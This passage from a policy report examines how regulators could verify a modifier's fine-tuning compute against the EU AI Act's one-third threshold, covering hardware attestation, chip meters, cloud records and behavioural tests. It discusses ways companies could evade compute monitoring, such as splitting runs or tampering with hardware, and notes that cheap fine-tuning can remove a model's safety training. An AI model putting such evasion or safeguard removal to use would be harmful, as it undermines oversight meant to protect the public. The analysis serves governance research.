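Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from the cloud company that runs the machine. A verifier checking a compute claim needs protection from the modifier, who may own the machine and be able to open it. Chantasantitam et al. and Spoczynski et al. both exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Research published in 2025 showed that physical access can defeat this kind of attestation.

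How much this matters depends on what the modifier stands to gain. In an April 2026 review of hardware mechanisms for AI governance, Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect, as long as evasion costs commercial actors more than compliance does. A company that crosses the one-third threshold when modifying an ordinary model mainly takes on paperwork, and tampering with its own servers to avoid that would make little sense. The duties for a systemic-risk model are heavier, so a company would have more reason to tamper.

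The obvious remedy is to run the attested program on a machine in a cloud company's data center. To cheat, a modifier would then need both help from the cloud company's staff and a way to defeat the chip's protection. A small company probably rents its machines already.

Attestation still leaves the record incomplete, because a chip signs a report only when a program requests one. A downstream developer can attest one run honestly and also train on other machines without attesting that work.

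### Meters built into chips

A chip that counted all its own operations would narrow this gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, introduces a broader security system that could do so. Its technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers new chip designs and equipment for retrofitting existing chips.

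The central component is a guarantee processor, a second chip housed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Ansari, it would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, count FLOP without double-counting, and destroy its secret keys if someone broke into the enclosure. It could also help prove that a chip did not perform certain operations. If a chip's meter recorded 10^22 FLOP in a year and attested programs accounted for all of them, the chip could not have done any hidden training. A modifier would still have to show that its list of chips was complete.

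Ansari describes two alternatives. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The other uses performance counters that H100s already contain, including one for FLOP. This would be the cheapest approach but also the easiest to defeat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them.

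Nobody has built a working tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. The total is 5.5 to 8 years.

The same review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, "near-term" means that only engineering is missing, and "requires R&D" means that there is no working prototype. None of the mechanisms below has the lowest rating, "speculative". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September follow-up on the use of finished models, gives rough estimates of two to three years for near-term mechanisms and five to ten for those that require R&D.

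| Mechanism | Readiness, April 2026 | Main weakness for a compute claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Cover one cloud company's machines |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable if customers cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can divide its work among companies |
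| Attestation with today's commercial chips | Near-term | Does not withstand physical attack |
| Attestation strong enough for regulators | Requires R&D | Mostly suited to small workloads |
| Meters built into chips | Requires R&D | Need new hardware and a full list of chips |

The rating for attestation may already be somewhat pessimistic. It was based partly on the view that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid used it to train models on eight. They did not test it on the hundreds of chips that a modifier near the threshold might use.

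### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already collect much of the evidence that built-in meters would provide. Ansari lists the type and number of chips a customer rents, the hours it uses them, how they are connected, and how much power and network capacity they consume. The companies gather these data for billing, planning and fraud detection.

The records do not show what the customer trained, because a host normally cannot see which model the customer started from, how many tokens the run used or whether it produced anything. Classifiers using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. They could help an auditor separate training hours from hours spent answering users' questions, but not a successful run from a failed experiment. The accuracy was also measured on customers who were not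 trying to disguise their activity.

The 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators by keeping records, verifying claims and, if necessary, cutting customers off. The United States had begun to move in this direction with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required American hosts to check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The order also set a reporting threshold for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The thousand chips in the running example would have been far below it. The effort ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

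The European Commission addresses its guidelines to model providers and gives cloud companies no role in confirming compute figures. A modifier would therefore have to ask its cloud company for a signed statement of its chip-hours. The company should be able to provide this easily because it has already billed the modifier.

### Several hosts and owned machines

A host's records cover only the compute that host supplied. A modifier could rent 60,000 H100-hours from each of two companies and show an auditor only one of the bills. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. He cites a calculation that a developer could have divided the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Hosts would struggle to notice such splitting unless they shared information.

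Dividing a run is becoming technically easier. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The 8-billion-parameter model in the running example is within that size range.

Machines that the modifier owns don't appear in any host's records. An electricity meter can reveal a very large cluster but is of little use here. At full speed and 700 watts per chip, H100s would use about 47,000 kilowatt-hours to reach the threshold in the running example. BLOOM's training used that much in 13 days, and spread over a year, it could go unnoticed in the electricity use of an ordinary office building.

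Financial records are more promising because they show what a developer pays for chips, whichever supplier it uses. An auditor could ask for all spending on cloud services and computer equipment, then check how many chip-hours each supplier provided. This would miss free research credits, machines borrowed from a partner and purchases by a sister company, so the developer should also have to declare those. A false declaration would at least be a clear lie to an auditor, which is riskier for the developer than an optimistic estimate of utilisation.

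### Hosted fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a model by uploading their data to a fine-tuning service instead of renting chips. The service trains the model on its own machines and often charges by the token. The provider knows the starting model, the method, and the number of tokens and passes through the data, so it could calculate the compute directly.

If the service also keeps the weights, its record can meet the completeness condition unusually well. When a company offers its own secret model for fine-tuning and never lets customers download the result, nobody else can train those weights, so the service's log contains every update made to them. With a systemic-risk model, however, the customer could still have used countable compute elsewhere to generate the data it uploaded. The log is also less conclusive for open models, because a customer may be able to train them elsewhere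 first and then upload the weights.

These are also the cases in which it is least clear who the modifier is. If control over the weights is an important factor, as the European Commission suggests in footnote 12 of its guidelines, the modifier in each of the main arrangements would probably be as follows.

| Who trains and who holds the weights | Likely modifier |
|---|---|
| The original provider trains the model and keeps the weights | The original provider, so the one-third threshold may not apply |
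| The original provider trains the model and gives the customer the weights | Unclear, though the customer's control counts towards it being the modifier |
| Another company trains an open model and gives the customer the weights | The customer |
| Another company trains an open model and keeps the weights | Unclear |

In the last arrangement, the service controls the weights, but the customer chooses the data and may sell the result under its own name. The Commission's rule on models developed on a company's behalf suggests that the customer is the modifier, whereas the footnote suggests that the service is. If a service counted as the modifier for all its customers, it would presumably have to compare each customer's version with the threshold separately, since each version has its own weights.

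A customer or auditor can check the service's count instead of relying on trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the service commits to hashes of the model's state at intervals during fine-tuning. The customer later chooses parts of the run, and a protected program on the service's processor recomputes them and reports only whether the results match, so the weights stay secret. The scheme helps customers check that a service did the work correctly. To set an upper limit on the compute used, an auditor would also need the service's assurance that its log includes every job on those weights.

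### An upper limit from chip-hours

Some companies can do without attestations or training records altogether, because all their chips running at peak speed could not have reached the threshold. The number of hours a company can use is

threshold / (peak speed × 3,600)

For the lowest fallback threshold and an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is

(3.33 × 10^22) / (989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 9,400 hours

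Operations count equally at any precision, so a company that cannot show it trained only in 16-bit arithmetic should use the lower, 8-bit limit.

| Threshold | FLOP | H100-hours, 16-bit | H100-hours, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 9,400 | 4,700 |
| Running example | 2.4 × 10^23 | 67,000 | 34,000 |
| Fallback, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 940,000 | 470,000 |

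If renting an H100 costs two dollars an hour, a company that spent less than about $9,400 on H100s is below every threshold in the table and needs only its bills as evidence. Most fine-tuning projects are probably this small. For other chips, the auditor has to use the peak speed of the fastest chip and number format available. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a server with eight of them could reach the lowest threshold in 11 days, compared with 24 days for a server with eight H100s.

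The records must cover the period from when the modifier received the original model to when it finished the modification. Last month's bill is not enough if the modifier has been training the same weights for a year. For a systemic-risk model, the period may have to start earlier, because the modifier could have generated its training data before it received the weights.

### Why machine totals are too high

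The limit is safe because it overstates the legal figure, often by a lot. It assumes that chips run at peak speed, which they never sustain for long. In the normal 16-bit training run that Asad and Grunseid measured, each B200 performed 627 trillion operations per second, about 28 per cent of its peak of roughly 2,250 trillion, so a calculation at peak speed would have overstated the run's compute more than threefold. The chips may also have done work that does not count towards the legal figure, such as evaluations and failed experiments.

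For a company with a successful product, most of the excess comes from serving customers. Eight H100s serving customers for a year use 70,080 chip-hours, which is above the limit of 67,000 in the running example even if the company has done no training. Such a company has to show which machines did work other than training.

The developer could attest the machines that serve customers rather than the ones that train models. If a server's signed reports show that it ran only a known program that answers questions and cannot change the model's weights, the auditor can leave its hours out of the total. The program should also log whether the developer kept any answers as training data. Asad and Grunseid put the slowdown for this kind of work at 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, though standard software can slow it by 30 to 40 per cent.

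A modifier closer to the threshold can combine an attested token count with the limit from chip-hours. Suppose the modifier in the running example used 100,000 H100-hours. At peak 16-bit speed, those hours could provide up to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold of 2.4 × 10^23. But 81,000 of them went into an attested run on 3 trillion tokens, so the auditor can calculate that run's compute from its token count and apply peak speed only to the remaining 19,000 hours.

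| Part of the total | H100-hours | FLOP if the rest was 16-bit | FLOP if the rest was 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested run | 81,000 | 1.44 × 10^23 | 1.44 × 10^23 |
| All other hours, at peak speed | 19,000 | 0.68 × 10^23 | 1.35 × 10^23 |
| Upper limit | 100,000 | 2.12 × 10^23 | 2.79 × 10^23 |

If the modifier can rule out 8-bit training in the remaining hours, it is below the threshold. Otherwise it has to account for about 5,500 more of those hours, for example with signed reports from the servers that answered its customers' questions.

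## What a verified figure would settle in law

A modifier might have an attested compute count for its main run and cloud bills for everything else, which together put its compute safely below a third of the original model's. Whether that figure helps depends on who can request it and what legal consequences it has. The AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers to request it, but those powers apply to providers, and a modifier below the one-third threshold claims not to be a provider.

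### What the Commission can demand

In its guidelines, the European Commission lists four enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, all available since 2 August 2026.

| Article | Power | Use in a dispute about modification compute |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the figure, the calculation behind it, and the bills or logs |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Test what the model can do, which reveals little about its compute |
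| 93 | Request measures, such as reducing risks or recalling the model | Deal with a provider that has neglected its duties |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalise neglected duties, refusals and false answers |

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* the day after the powers took effect.

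The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before formally requesting information, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supply it.

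A proof of training cannot rule out work done outside a company's records, but fines for false answers partly make up for this. The Commission can ask a company to declare that it did no unrecorded work that counts toward the threshold. If the company hid enough training to cross the threshold, it is a provider by the Commission's own criterion and can be fined. Someone must still discover the false declaration, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends protected channels through which employees of AI developers and cloud companies could report one.

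An evaluation under Article 92 is mainly a fallback. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess the provider's compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an online interface or to the source code. With a training program's source code, the experts could check how much compute one training step takes, but not how many steps the company ran.

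### Whether the powers reach a modifier below the threshold

Article 91 allows requests to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". It does not mention companies that might be providers. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader and lets the Commission question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement by a large platform. On a narrow reading of Article 91, the Commission could not demand the compute figure from a company that modified a model until it had established that the company is a provider, and it would need the figure to establish that.

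The narrow reading would let any company avoid questions by denying that it is a provider, which the legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result under its own name arguably fits the Act's definition of a provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* reproduces. The one-third threshold is only the Commission's interpretation of when the result counts as a new model, so the Commission could provisionally treat the company as a provider and send the request. If the company refused and challenged a fine in court, the judges would have to decide whether it was a provider, and the fine would have no legal basis if it was not.

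This wider reading seems more workable, but the wording does not settle the matter.

A modifier with good evidence has little reason to fight over the legal uncertainty. The European Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", and the AI Office is free to ask informally, just as a modifier is free to answer with its cloud bills. The uncertainty is more useful to a company whose compute figure would not hold up if checked.

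The AI Office also needs a reason to look at a particular modifier, because modifiers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems may lodge a reasoned complaint about its provider. The Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its tasks.

### The original provider and the cloud company

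The Commission can more easily obtain the other half of the ratio, the original model's training compute. Unless an open-source exemption applies, Article 53 requires the original provider to document this figure, and Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation. Article 91 also covers additional information, but only what is necessary to assess the compliance of the provider that receives the request. The Commission would therefore need a broad reading of the article to ask the original provider for records of another company's fine-tuning. The original provider usually has no such records unless the modifier used its hosted fine-tuning service.

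The original provider of a systemic-risk model may also be accountable for modifications below the threshold. The Commission assumes that the provider cannot foresee how a modification above the threshold changes the systemic risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones. When checking compliance by the original provider, the AI Office could therefore ask it how its risk assessment accounted for customers who fine-tune away the model's safeguards.

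Cloud companies hold the best records for setting an upper limit on the compute used, but Article 91 does not cover them unless they are providers themselves. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Commission has legal authority over these companies' data. They note that around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation or would have to enforce its law abroad. They discuss a voluntary alternative in which AI developers request their own usage records from the cloud company and submit them as proof of compliance. For a modifier below the threshold, this avoids the question of whether anyone could have demanded the records.

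### The legal weight of a proof

A company gains no special legal status by submitting a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation. Article 91 does not prescribe any form of evidence, and the guidelines leave the estimation method open. The AI Office could accept a proof to support a reported figure, but it could equally accept a spreadsheet and an invoice.

Technical standards could only partly change this. Once the EU has harmonised standards for general-purpose AI, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties, but that presumption doesn't determine whether a modifier near the threshold has those duties. The Commission could help such a modifier more directly by amending the guidelines to specify which evidence it will normally accept. It has invited researchers and companies to contribute to future revisions.

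Without such evidence, the AI Office would have to rely on rough comparisons. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, and treating a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. They say honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a lower cut-off would lead to false accusations. The tenfold test would expose a modifier that reported a twentieth of its compute, but not one that reported using 32 per cent of the original model's compute when it had used 36 per cent.

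### Small modifications with large effects

Even an exact compute figure would not establish whether the modified model is more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how a modifier can increase risk by improving a model's capabilities or by weakening its safeguards. Weakening safeguards can take very little training. The paper cites a study in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and another in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it.

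In the running example, full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

or about 16 minutes on one H100 at 50 per cent utilisation. The threshold is 500,000 times higher. If those 10 million tokens taught the model to comply with requests that it used to refuse, a verified compute figure would correctly show that the modifier is far below the threshold, and would be no help in assessing the danger.

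Capabilities can also improve a great deal below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its compute for R1 on post-training, the stage that taught the model to reason. If the other 80 per cent went into the base model, post-training took a quarter as much compute as the base model. A different company doing the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model would have produced one of the best-known reasoning models of its time and still stayed below the one-third threshold.

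The "significant change" test could in principle apply whether the verified figure is low or high, but a modifier with a low figure could reasonably rely on the Commission's assurance that most fine-tuning is exempt. A high figure is less conclusive, because the compute criterion is only indicative and the modifier can still contest it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulatory oversight and further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can quantify it and measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They argue only for using compute to select models for a closer look, not that it measures how dangerous a model is.

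Some of these advantages carry over to modifications better than others. A company can calculate the compute of a planned fine-tuning run before it starts, but can test the model's behaviour only afterwards. The threshold also exempts almost every small fine-tuner from an expensive evaluation. But compute correlates less closely with capabilities for modifications. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, acknowledge that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can greatly improve particular skills with little compute, and that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Outsiders can also verify the compute used in a giant pre-training run more easily than the compute used in a modification that a company could spread over a few dozen ordinary servers.

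Industry opinion is divided. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points to growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk, though Cohere develops models and so has an interest in the outcome. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports compute "for now" and asks for an optional test based on capabilities. It argues that providers have to track compute anyway, for example to work out their energy consumption. That is true, but modifiers below the threshold have no such duty.

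Ansari finds that recent research on AI governance is beginning to agree that compute thresholds are useful for preliminary screening but insufficient on their own. The rule for modifiers only partly reflects this view. The Commission provides for a case-by-case assessment of models above the threshold, so the compute figure serves as a filter for them. Models below the threshold are in practice not assessed further, although a dangerous modification that used little compute would fall into this group.

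### Comparing the models' behaviour

An alternative is to test how much the model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways of doing this. It is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators test the original and the modified model on tasks of increasing difficulty and give each a level in four cognitive domains. If a_i and b_i are the two models' levels in domain i, the distance between them is

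d = Σ |a_i − b_i|

and the modified model counts as new if d exceeds a chosen limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it can add up over successive modifications. If one company raises a model's level by 0.4 in one domain and the next raises it by 0.3 in another, the total distance is 0.7, while the largest single difference is still 0.4. A regulator could therefore use the sum to detect gradual change along a chain of modifiers, provided that they don't undo each other's changes.

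The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose both models are 80 per cent accurate on questions with four options. Unrelated models would both be right on 64 per cent of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent, so c_exp is about 0.65. If the models are right on the same 80 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of the rest, c_obs is 0.9 and κ is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. κ depends heavily on the choice of questions, which is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for general-purpose models.

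Behavioural tests avoid the hardest problem with compute figures because the evaluator examines the finished model. It does not matter whether the modifier kept complete records or trained on somebody else's machines. If the original is an open model and the modified one is on sale, the AI Office could test both as an ordinary customer, without relying on Article 92.

The tests also have weaknesses. The most serious is that they can miss the loss of safeguards, because a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may have the same capabilities as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a change in a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change its risk while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a propensity profile to future work. They also set no limit for either measure, because they regard that as a policy decision. A modifier could not know before training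 whether it would exceed such a limit, and it could train the model to answer known test questions as the original did.

They also consider proxies that are easier to measure, including money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. Compute is an uneven proxy because a company can alter a model's behaviour without any training, by reducing the numerical precision of its weights. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

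Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a protocol for measuring how modifications change a model's behaviour, but they report no experiments that link compute to that change. Researchers would take several models, vary one kind of modification systematically and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. If some quantity predicts the change well enough, regulators can base a threshold on it.

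Researchers could test the Commission's one-third figure in this way at modest cost. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, a modification at the threshold takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $3,400 at the rates in the running example. Runs at 1, 10, 33 and 50 per cent of the original training compute would cost less than $10,000 per model, excluding evaluations. The results might not hold for much larger models, but they would provide more evidence than the Commission gave for its figure.

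### Duties for the original provider instead

Williams and colleagues would put most of the burden on original developers, requiring them to mitigate the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They also recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. They would impose direct duties on downstream developers only later, and only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

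Their main argument is practical. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, their number is growing, and regulation tends to burden small companies more. Many downstream developers also know too little about the original model to assess the effects of their changes. However, the original developer cannot predict every modification, and strict duties might lead it to forbid harmless ones. It also has little control over what others do with the weights once it has published them.

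The one-third threshold is a form of the direct regulation that Williams and colleagues would hold in reserve. It keeps the number of regulated companies small, as Williams and colleagues would want, but selects companies by how much compute they used in training rather than by how much risk they added. Requiring the original provider to make safeguards harder to remove would address the 10-million-token example without anyone having to verify a modifier's compute.

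### What verification is worth to a small firm

For most modifiers of ordinary models, verification costs almost nothing, because a cloud bill already shows that they are below the threshold. Verification costs more when the bill is too high to rule out a crossing. In the running example, a firm near the threshold could pay about $70,000 for confidential computing or $270,000 for an exact rerun, while zero-knowledge proofs would cost far more.

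In return, the firm avoids duties that cover only its own modification. Much of the documentation those duties require would describe the same facts as the evidence for its compute figure. A firm with nothing to hide may therefore find it cheaper to accept that it is a provider than to prove that it is not, though it would then clearly be subject to the Commission's powers and fines. Such a firm may most want to avoid publishing the data summary, particularly if it collected trillions of tokens from the web.

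The balance is different for systemic-risk models. If a model is in that class because of its compute, the threshold is at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3.7 million in H100 time at 50 per cent utilisation. Attesting a run of that size might add $900,000. But a credible figure below the threshold would spare the modifier the much heavier duties of a systemic-risk provider, which last as long as the model remains on the market. This also gives it more reason to understate its compute, in which case the risks that its changes created may go unassessed. The Commission would therefore have good reason to ask such a company for stronger evidence than an invoice and its own calculation.

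Few small firms would face that request, because reaching the threshold takes about $940,000 of H100 time even at peak 8-bit speed. A firm that spent much less can rely on its bills to show that it stayed below the threshold, as long as they cover any private training data it paid to generate with another company's model.
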